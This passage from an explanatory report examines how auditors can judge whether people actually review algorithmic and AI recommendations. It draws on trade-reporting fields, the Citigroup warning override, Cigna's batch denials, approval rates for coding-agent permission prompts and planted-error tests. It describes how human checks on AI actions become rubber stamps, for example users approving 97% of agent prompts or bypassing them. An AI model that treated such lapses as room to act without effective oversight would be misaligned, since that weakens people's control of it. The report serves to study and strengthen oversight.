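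The finished report names nobody at Firm X, although an employee may have answered the client's call, typed in the order and checked it twice. "NORE" means that the execution decision came from outside the firm, and does not rule out human involvement.

### When an algorithm proposes and a trader clicks

Keller's order is harder because both she and the software had a part in it. For the execution field, Article 9(4) requires the firm to determine whether the person or the algorithm was "primarily responsible" when both are involved, using criteria it set beforehand. The Article does not specify those criteria.

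When several people make an investment decision together, Article 8 of the Regulation requires the firm to name the person with primary responsibility, again under its own predetermined criteria. The article has no equivalent rule for a person and an algorithm, so the firm must first work out which of them "makes" the decision. The UK's version, in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, has the same gap.

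Suppose Keller's firm treats whoever releases an order as responsible for it, while a rival firm treats whoever chose the share and the quantity as responsible. Keller's firm will report her code, and the rival will report an algorithm's code for an identical order that its trader released in the same way. Both entries may be correct. A supervisor comparing the two firms might conclude that people make the decisions at one and machines make them at the other, although the firms differ only in how they fill in the form.

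The single value also does not show what each party contributed. The report names Keller whether she reads the latest accounts and cuts the order from 10,000 shares to 4,000 or clicks "send" while talking to a colleague. At the rival firm, a trader may study every proposal and reject half of them, but the reports on the remaining trades will all name the algorithm.

Anyone relying on these fields should therefore ask for the firm's criteria, in the version that applied on the day of the trade. If the firm uses a trader's code only for orders where the trader changed the share, price or quantity, the code indicates that she made such a change, and an auditor can check this by comparing the software's proposal with the order. If the firm uses the code of whoever clicks "send", the code gives only some support to claim 2, that the named person gave the approval. The auditor still needs the log-in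 records to rule out software that enters the same trader's code for everyone on the desk.

A firm may have reasons to name either a trader or an algorithm in its record of an order. Naming a trader makes it look as if people are in charge, but it also directs investigators to that trader if the order turns out to be abusive. The firm can protect the trader by naming an algorithm, but that can lead to questions about how it tested its code.

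### What precise times can refute

Trading venues must be able to supply order times in a format that includes microseconds (millionths of a second). Suppose a venue's records show a share price changing at 10:00:00 and a firm's order arriving 85 microseconds later. People need roughly 200,000 microseconds, a fifth of a second, to react to something on a screen. If the order was a response to the new price, nobody approved that particular order after seeing the price.

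A trader's click could land just after a price change by chance, so a single order with that timing doesn't prove that an algorithm reacted to the change. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a hundred such orders in one morning. Even then, the timing only rules out a human decision about each individual order, because a person may have chosen the strategy the day before and limited how much the algorithm could spend.

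Both times in the example come from the same venue, so they are easy to compare. An auditor who compares the venue's records with the firm's own log has to allow for two clocks that may differ. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574, as adopted in 2016, allowed clocks to differ from universal time by at most 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading and one second for voice trading.

Under the tighter limit, clock error could account for the whole 85-microsecond gap, but the true gap would still be far too short for a person to react. Under the looser limit, the auditor could conclude nothing from an apparent gap of 0.3 seconds between a price change and a telephone order.

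Under MiFID II, high-frequency trading involves systems that place or execute individual orders without human intervention, at high speed and in large numbers. Firms that trade this way must keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, in the format specified by Delegated Regulation 2017/589. These records can help an investigator reconstruct what an algorithm did, but the investigator should not expect them to contain evidence that a person reviewed each order. If a trader's code appeared in the investment decision field for thousands of orders a minute, that would be a reason to question the firm's criteria for filling in the field.

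Long gaps are much less informative than short ones. If Keller's order reaches the venue 40 seconds after the price changes, she may have spent the time reading about company Z or away from her desk. Someone may also have programmed the software to wait that long. The venue cannot tell when the proposal appeared on her screen, so an auditor would need the firm's own software log just to measure how long she had it in front of her.

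### Recorded calls

MiFID II also requires investment firms to record telephone conversations and electronic communications about trades on their own account and about clients' orders. Firms must normally keep the recordings for five years. These recordings can be the best evidence of deliberation in the regime, because they sometimes include people explaining what they are doing.

Suppose Keller rings a broker and says, "Our model proposes 10,000, but Z publishes its results tomorrow, so make it 4,000." The software's log contains a proposal for 10,000 shares, and the broker's system contains an order for 4,000. Together with the recording of the call, these records strongly support claim 4, that she examined the case, and claim 5, that her judgment could have changed the outcome. The broker's copy of the order is also an independent record.

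Most clicks have no call recording, because a trader who agrees with the software can send the order without speaking to anyone. Recorded calls are therefore most likely to provide evidence of review for orders that a trader questioned or changed.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Two years later, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, each published findings on the incident.

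The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. A tool for working out the basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the firm's order system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value. This created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size, but in only one field. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the price defaulted to minus 1 and the field showed minus 58 million, close enough to what the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

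At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings in a single list. The trader could see only the first 18 and would have had to scroll to read the rest, 18 at a time. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks, the only kind a trader could override. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the first without scrolling down.

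A more careful reader might not have learned much from the list. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the value.

The hard blocks stopped orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, for final confirmation. The trader clicked "OK", although the total was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell.

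The orders went to an algorithm that divides a large order into small parts and sells them over the day. Other controls suspended most of the orders, but the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 09:10:30, when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

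The published times rule out a full review of the warnings. The first pop-up appeared at 08:56, and orders were reaching the algorithm by 08:56:40. The trader therefore had at most 40 seconds for both pop-ups, or less than 0.06 seconds for each of the 711 warnings. The trader could have read the 18 visible lines in 40 seconds, but the times do not show whether that happened.

A log entry of "soft warnings overridden" would have been accurate and named the right person. The trader could also have stopped the whole basket with "Cancel all", so claim 5 was true. Claim 3, that the reviewer had the material open, was true only of the first 18 lines, although the second pop-up displayed the wrong total. A report naming the trader for the investment decision and the algorithm for the execution would probably have been correct, but no person-or-algorithm field would have shown that an effective examination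 was missing.

The regulators put much of the blame on Citigroup. The FCA called the pop-up poorly designed and criticised the firm for letting traders override many alerts without reading them. The PRA found that traders could easily "click through" the pop-ups. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the same control in London would have stopped the order whether or not the trader read the alerts.

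Other people could have intervened too. The algorithm's monitoring system generated 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds, but the desk covering for absent colleagues that morning did not escalate them. Its staff were phoning colleagues across the firm to find out why the market had fallen.

ESMA's 2026 briefing includes guidance on hard and soft blocks. According to the law firm Linklaters, it draws on a supervisory exercise that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets. An auditor who finds a record of an overridden warning should ask to see the screen the person was looking at and check how many warnings that person dismissed with the same click.

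### Whether other sectors could copy the field

The lender could adapt the person-or-algorithm field to record "employee 118" or "scoring model 4.2" beside each refusal, and add a second field identifying whoever released the letter. These fields would show what the lender says happened to loan 502, whereas IOSCO's levels of human involvement describe how a process is supposed to work.

The main advantage is that the lender would have to record whether the model or an employee made each decision before anyone complained. If it had attributed 95% of its refusals to the model, it could hardly claim in court later that its employees made them. The codes would also let an auditor find every refusal by a particular version of the model, which Article 12 of the AI Act does not clearly guarantee. The trading rules have applied since January 2018 and cover enormous numbers of transactions, so the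 idea is practical at a large scale.

But the lender would have a much stronger incentive than an investment firm to name a person. Entering "scoring model 4.2" would come close to admitting that Article 22 of the GDPR applied. Keller's firm cannot avoid the algorithmic trading rules by naming her, because on ESMA's reading her order counts as algorithmic trading whichever code the firm reports. If the lender also wrote its own criteria for who was "primarily responsible", it could lawfully name employee 118 every time she clicked "confirm".

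Supervision of lending is also weaker. Financial regulators receive reports on individual trades and can ask venues for the orders behind them, so they can look for implausible patterns across thousands of entries. A data protection regulator may see no records from the lender until an applicant complains. The regulator might then mistake an entry such as "employee 118" for evidence of review, which would be worse than having no such field.

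The case for copying the field into lending records is stronger if a regulator writes the criteria and receives the data regularly. The entry would then at least mean the same thing at every lender, and a lender that named an employee for every refusal would stand out. The entry would still be the lender's own statement about who decided, so an auditor would need other records to check whether the named employee had examined the application.

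## Inferring review from timing, access and override rates

Someone checking whether the lender's employee examined an application will rarely find a record that anyone made for that purpose. But the lender probably keeps other useful records. Its software times each case so that managers can plan shifts, its security team logs who opens which customer's file, and its data scientists count how often staff depart from the scoring model. From these an auditor can work out:

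- dwell time, which is the logged time from when a case opens on the reviewer's screen to when she enters a decision;
- access, meaning which of the underlying documents she opened;
- the override rate, which is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change or reject.

If dwell time is logged only to plan shifts, an employee has little reason to leave a file open for show, but that changes once her manager sets a target for it. However, the software may measure something slightly different from what the auditor wants to measure. Timing, access and override rates are also much better at ruling out a review than at proving one.

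### What an average of 60 seconds rules out

Suppose the employee confirmed 480 refusals in an eight-hour day, spending an average of 60 seconds on each. A typical file contains 600 words and takes 150 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. In eight hours she could have read at most 192 files, so she confirmed at least 288 refusals (60%) without reading the whole file that day.

That is enough to refute a statement such as "our credit officers read every file in full". The reading speed is an assumption, but to keep up she would have had to read 600 words a minute all day, without a break or any time to think about the figures.

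A lender's claim that its credit officers review every file can be true even when the logged review times are short. An experienced officer may need only the income, the debts and the reason for the refusal, which might come to 100 words and take 25 seconds to read. An auditor should therefore find out what the lender's procedure requires a reviewer to check, and time a few people doing those checks properly.

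The average also shows little about any particular loan, so the auditor needs the time for each case. Loan 502 may have been one of the files she read in full. But the average would still be 60 seconds if she had confirmed 479 refusals in two seconds each and left the last file open for seven hours and 44 minutes.

### Idle time, batches and earlier reading

Even the time logged for a single case can mislead. If the employee opens loan 502 at 12:30, goes to lunch, and confirms the refusal five seconds after she returns at 13:10, the log will show a dwell time of 40 minutes.

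Software can try to subtract idle time, but it can only estimate it from mouse and keyboard activity. Researchers who study doctors' use of electronic health records have the same problem. The review *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found 58 articles that measured how long people actively used a system, and only 34 defined active use or cited an article that did. Epic, a large vendor, uses a five-second threshold for inactivity. If the lender's software counted only the five seconds after each action, an employee who read for 150 seconds and scrolled every 30 seconds would be recorded as active for only about 25.

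Batch work can make dwell times misleadingly long or short. If the employee opens 40 files in separate tabs at 09:00, works through them and confirms them all at 10:00, each file has a dwell time of an hour. An auditor can catch this by adding up the times, because 40 hours of dwell time in one hour means the files were open together. If the employee instead reads the 40 cases in a spreadsheet and then clicks through them in the loan software, each may show a dwell time of one second. A single click can also cover many items, as when the Citigroup trader dismissed a list of 711 warnings.

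A careful reviewer looks careless if she read the records earlier, as Moreau, the tablet maker's reviewer, would if she had read her 40 batch records hours before signing them. At the lender, the auditor should total the time the employee had the file open across all sessions, and ask about paper copies, phone calls and colleagues who prepared the case. A very short dwell time is strong evidence against examination (claim 4) only after the auditor has ruled out these other explanations.

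### Checking logs against direct observation

Hospitals have tested how well such logs match what people do. According to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, a review of the field, the best check is a time-and-motion study, in which an observer watches staff work and records the times.

*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with observers' records for 101 patient visits. The log captured every step in the electronic record, while the observers noted the physician's log-in for only 76 visits and the log-off for 72. The two sources differed little on average, but the standard deviation, which measures how much the difference varied between visits, was more than six times the average difference for both steps. Such a log therefore seems more trustworthy for an average over many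 cases than for a single case.

The study compared times and did not measure attention. An observer can confirm when a physician logged in but can't tell what she took in from the screen. An eye tracker could show whether the loan officer looked at the line about the repaid debt, but not whether she compared it with the system's recommendation.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds a case

The best-known dispute over dwell time concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. An algorithm flags claims where the test or treatment does not match a diagnosis on Cigna's list, and company doctors sign off on the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

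Someone reading 240 words a minute gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds. At that rate per denial, all 300,000 denials would have taken doctors about 100 hours. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides filed in a class action by patients, Cigna said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and would not support the patients' case anyway. But the scorecards that ProPublica saw allow a rough check that needs no timer, only an accurate count of denials. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the scorecard figures were total denials.

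Cigna's better argument is about what a review must include. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. If 50 claims are for the same test with the same uncovered diagnosis, a doctor who knows the policy could perhaps decide them all together, and the time per claim would mean little. That would be a defence of deciding by rule, but it would not show that a doctor considered any individual patient.

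The court has so far been unsympathetic to this defence. Cigna's plans stated that a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

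He did not find that they had spent 1.2 seconds, because at that stage of a US case the court generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would breach the law. The court also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves.

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of three million members, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the timetable the parties proposed in August, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request.

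Cigna also timed its doctors on slower work. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, reported that the company tracked every minute its staff doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. A copy of the article on the website of PNHP, a US doctors' organisation, lists the times shown on the company's dashboards in early 2022, including four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Four minutes may or may not be enough for a proper review, and a log full of four-minute entries would mainly be evidence that the doctors kept to the expected time.

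### Robo-signing

In the US foreclosure scandal of 2010, a high rate of signing raised the suspicion that employees had not reviewed the documents they signed, and sworn testimony confirmed it. To repossess a home in many states, a mortgage company had to give the court an affidavit in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the loan. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed affidavits for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. That is about one a minute, assuming 21 eight-hour working days a month.

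Signing one document a minute did not prove that he had failed to read them, since some may have been short. But in a June 2010 deposition in a Maine case, he agreed that when he signed an affidavit he knew only the borrower's name, the figures and whether he had authority to sign. Journalists and lawyers called the practice "robo-signing".

Each affidavit looked like the product of a proper review. It named a real employee who had signed it, so claims 1 and 2 were true. The homeowner's lawyer found out what review had taken place by asking him under oath what he did when a document reached his desk. An auditor at the lender can ask the lender's employee the same question, preferably with the log of her 480 confirmations at hand.

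### Whether anyone opened the documents

Access logs are evidence of whether the reviewer had the case material open, which is claim 3. They can also undermine claim 4, because a reviewer cannot examine a document without seeing it.

Suppose the log for the 480 refusals shows that the employee opened the one-page summary every time but the bank statements in only 60 cases. If loan 502 is among the other 420, and the repaid debt appears only in the bank statements, she could not have noticed the system's mistake, even if she spent ten minutes on the summary.

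This is also the more serious allegation against Cigna. Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors saw no patient records. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but when it later told the court what the doctors reviewed, it did not mention the patient's medical records.

Reading a patient's medical record could change the decision. Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One case cannot show how often this would happen, and few patients get as far as an outside review. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

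An access log may not accurately show which documents a reviewer read. Some software loads every document as soon as a case opens, so the log can show seven documents "opened" in the same second although the reviewer looked at none of them. The log can also miss documents she read on a printout or a colleague's screen, or key figures she saw on a summary page that the software builds from the documents. The simplest check is for the auditor to open a test file in the lender's software, click on some documents and not others, and see which entries appear.

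A missing log entry is evidence that something didn't happen only if the log would have recorded it. In the Cigna case, three of the six plaintiffs lost two of their claims because the company's records contained no PxDx denial letters for them. A Cigna medical officer swore that every denial based on PxDx review produced such a letter. These plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of the algorithm but offered no evidence of this, so the court found no genuine dispute that PxDx had played no part in their denials. Someone who thinks a lender's access log is incomplete will similarly need evidence, such as an email in which the reviewer discussed a file that, according to the log, they never opened.

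A correction is much better evidence that a reviewer read a document than a log entry showing that she opened it. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, told Rucker and Armstrong about a newborn who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. A nurse had listed the mother as the patient, and Day noticed and fixed the mistake. She probably could not have done that without examining the case. Edits like this in an audit trail are good evidence of claim 4 for those cases, but not for others the same person handled.

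### What an override rate can show

Over a few months, the lender's system makes 2,000 recommendations, and the employee overrides four of them. An override rate of 0.2% looks like rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the system is nearly always right. The rate depends on three unknown quantities:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those she overrides) + (share that are right × share of those she overrides)

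An employee who overrides four of 2,000 recommendations has an override rate of 0.2%, whether only four were wrong or 100 were wrong and she missed 96. A rate of zero could come from an employee who never looks at the recommendations or from a careful one whose system made no mistakes that month. A high rate also proves little, since an employee who overrode one recommendation in ten at random would have a rate of 10%.

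To tell these apart, the auditor has to estimate how many recommendations were wrong. Complaints and appeals are a poor guide because so few people make them. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long patients would need care. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those reversals don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, which could be almost none or almost all of them.

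A blind recheck of a random sample avoids this problem. The lender picks 200 of the 2,000 recommendations at random and has experienced officers decide each case without seeing what the system recommended or what the employee did. Suppose they find 10 wrong recommendations. That is 5% of the sample, which suggests about 100 errors among the 2,000. By that estimate, the employee caught 4% of the errors if all four of her overrides were correct, and fewer if any were mistaken.

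With 10 errors in a sample of 200, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate is wide, from about 2.4% to 9.0%.

| | Share of recommendations wrong | Errors among 2,000 | Most she can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 2.4% | 48 | 4 of 48, about 8% |
| Estimate | 5% | 100 | 4 of 100, or 4% |
| High end | 9.0% | 180 | 4 of 180, about 2% |

Even at the low end, she missed more than 90% of the errors. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so mistakes by the rechecking officers could still change the result. If they wrongly faulted 2% of correct recommendations, about four of their ten "errors" would be false. That would leave about 60 real errors among the 2,000, and she could have caught up to 7% of them. The officers must also work from the same documents as the employee, or they will blame her for errors she could not have spotted.

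After those checks, the lender could not credibly call her review an effective safeguard, but the figures would not prove that she ignored the files. She may have read each one and been persuaded by the recommendation, or the errors may have been hard to see. The lender could test her more directly by placing cases with known answers among the real ones.

A low override rate can also reflect pressure on staff. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. An employee under that pressure could study every file and still almost never depart from the algorithm, so claim 4 would be true of her but claim 5 largely false.

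### Why agreement does not measure influence

A 99.8% agreement rate does not show what share of the decisions the AI made. Suppose two employees each agree with the system in 1,996 of 2,000 cases. One works out her own answer from the file before she looks at the recommendation, so the system has almost no influence on her decisions. The other copies the recommendation without opening the file, so the system settles nearly all of that employee's cases.

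Disagreement is no better a measure of review. If an employee always cuts the recommended loan by €500, she never agrees with the system, yet it determines every amount she approves. The lender would need to know what she would have decided without the recommendation, which no log of ordinary cases records. To find out, it would have to withhold the recommendation in some cases and compare the results.

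### Approvals of coding agents' actions

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, produce far more approval data than a loan desk does. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these requests.

Anthropic said most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but such a high approval rate suggested many users were clicking by reflex. Both could be true, and the 97% rate does not show how much each contributes. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default in which software, instead of the user, checks most actions, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human approval. It supported its argument with a separate test using planted dangerous commands, which is better evidence of whether people notice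 a problem.

Comparing rejection rates within the same data is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. This is hard to explain if users are simply unwilling to say no. They may read plans more closely because plans matter more and come up less often. But users can also reject a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a routine command, so the gap does not measure attention alone.

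The 97% also excludes actions that triggered no prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or set the agent to stop prompting them about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions.

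When reading the log of such a tool, the source of each approval matters more than the overall approval rate. If an agent attempts 1,000 actions, a saved rule might allow 800 of them, and the user might be prompted about the other 200 and approve 194. The log would then show 994 permitted actions, of which a person approved only 194. If the log marks all 994 as "allowed", it cannot support even claim 2 for any particular action.

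### Code review at a company with an AI target

Software companies also keep detailed records of people reviewing each other's work. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague may comment on it, approve it or send it back. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

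The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and the pattern of review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
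| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have been running out of time, which is how He and colleagues interpret the pattern. This is an inference from one company's figures over time, with no comparison group for the change in review.

A silent approval is as ambiguous as the lender's "confirm" entry. The trend is more informative than any single approval, because comments would have increased with the workload if reviewers had maintained the same scrutiny and found problems at the same rate. A comment about a specific line of code is good evidence that the commenter looked at that line.

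About 38% of the entries in the review records came from bots, so the researchers had to clean the data before counting anything. An auditor who counted every entry as a human review would have greatly overstated how much reviewing people did. A lender's records could mislead an auditor in the same way if its software confirms some refusals automatically.

Their timing data suggest that elapsed time is an unreliable measure of effort. After the target, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments, so reviewers were not simply approving AI-written code without scrutiny. But some of the extra time was probably waiting, since a change that sits in a queue for two days between two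 short reviews is recorded as taking two days.

Less human review did not lead to an obvious rise in mistakes. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing reviews might have found little, or the automated reviewers may have caught the problems. Some faults may also take longer to appear than the one or two weeks in which the researchers looked for follow-up fixes. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage.

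## Testing reviewers with cases whose answer is known

The lender can most easily tell whether an employee reads the file when the system's recommendation is wrong and the file proves it. The lender can therefore produce evidence that its staff examine cases (claim 4) by giving them some recommendations it knows are wrong. It can also hide the recommendation in some cases, or have a second person decide the same cases from scratch.

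*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for this kind of testing. It proposes replacing "nominal human-in-the-loop claims" with explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently.

### Planting a wrong recommendation

A known-answer case has an established correct answer, and the tester places it among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches an error. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgments in science, lists steps for building one. Adapted to the loan desk, they might look like this:

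1. Establish the answer independently. Two senior credit officers decide a closed application without seeing any recommendation, and both grant the loan.
2. Keep a verified reference. The lender stores the original file and the officers' reasons where the reviewer cannot see them.
3. Introduce one known error. The test team changes the recommendation to "refuse" because of a €6,000 debt, although the bank statements show that the applicant repaid it.
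4. Record the conditions. The case enters the ordinary queue under an invented name, and the software logs what the employee opened, how long she took and what she decided.

An employee who overrides every refusal would catch all the planted errors without reading the files. The lender must therefore also count how often she overrides correct recommendations, and ask her reason for each override. A reason such as "Debt repaid in March, see statement" is good evidence that she examined the planted case.

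The scoring should also distinguish mistakes made by following the system from other mistakes. In a simulation with trainee doctors, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted an answer as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. If the right loan is €12,000 and the system recommends €8,000, an employee who approves €8,000 has probably followed the system, while one who approves €10,000 has made a different mistake.

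A missed error does not show why the employee missed it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests also measuring how many planted faults a reviewer catches unaided. If the employee finds the repaid debt when someone asks her to check the file, but misses similar errors in the queue, she has the skill, and the likely causes are haste, inattention or trust in the system. If she misses errors in both settings, she may need training.

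### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the employee catches 20 planted errors out of 20. If her true miss rate is m, her chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)^20. The highest miss rate that would still give her a 5% chance of one is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So at 95% confidence, she could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors. To bring that limit below 5%, she has to catch 59 out of 59, and a single miss considerably raises the number of cases needed.

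| Planted errors | Missed | Upper limit on her miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 59 | 0 | 4.95% |
| 93 | 1 | just under 5% |

If one case in 50 is planted, she has to work through 2,950 cases to meet 59 planted ones. The lender could reach 59 faster by pooling the results of ten employees, but the limit would then apply to the team's average, and one of the ten might still be confirming every case without reading it.

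Identifying a poor reviewer takes far fewer cases than confirming a good one. If a reviewer misses all five of five planted errors, we can be 95% confident that her miss rate is at least 55%, because 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each error and that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Testing her with twenty repaid debts shows little about whether she would notice a forged payslip.

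### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have long tested security screeners with cases whose answer is known. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. A screener's hit rate is the share of these added images that the screener detects. Under an EU regulation, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they resume work.

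Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Earlier studies had reported about 80% to 90%.

Fifty-one professional screeners rated 600 of these images. They considered 34% unrealistic, because the item was oddly placed or because no terrorist would hide it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images where the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8% where it had added the threat to a bag.

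Screeners can sometimes recognise a planted image because it looks artificial, so Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the hit rate to overstate how many real threats screeners would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 88% hit rate because the two come from different tests. Still, the 88% hit rate is not a reliable measure of the share of real weapons that screeners catch.

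The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do better on TIP also do better on a separate certification test. A lender could similarly use planted cases to find employees who miss far more of them than their colleagues do.

### Doctors given wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have used planted errors to study automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

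| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No real AI system produced the suggestions, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to what they take to be AI advice, not how often a working product would mislead them.

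Later experiments used the output of real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

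The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than that. The average includes the three cases with correct advice, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

A related trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The warnings may have made these physicians read the advice more carefully, or the physicians may have trusted the traffic light instead.

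Experience seems to protect some reviewers from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only 7 times out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it 19 times out of 30 in both conditions.

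*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, reports much smaller effects. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 readings (0.6%), and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so if all 12 were among them, wrong advice caused harm about one time in ten. A lender's reviewers will likewise look much better if it divides the errors they missed by all cases rather than by the number of wrong recommendations.

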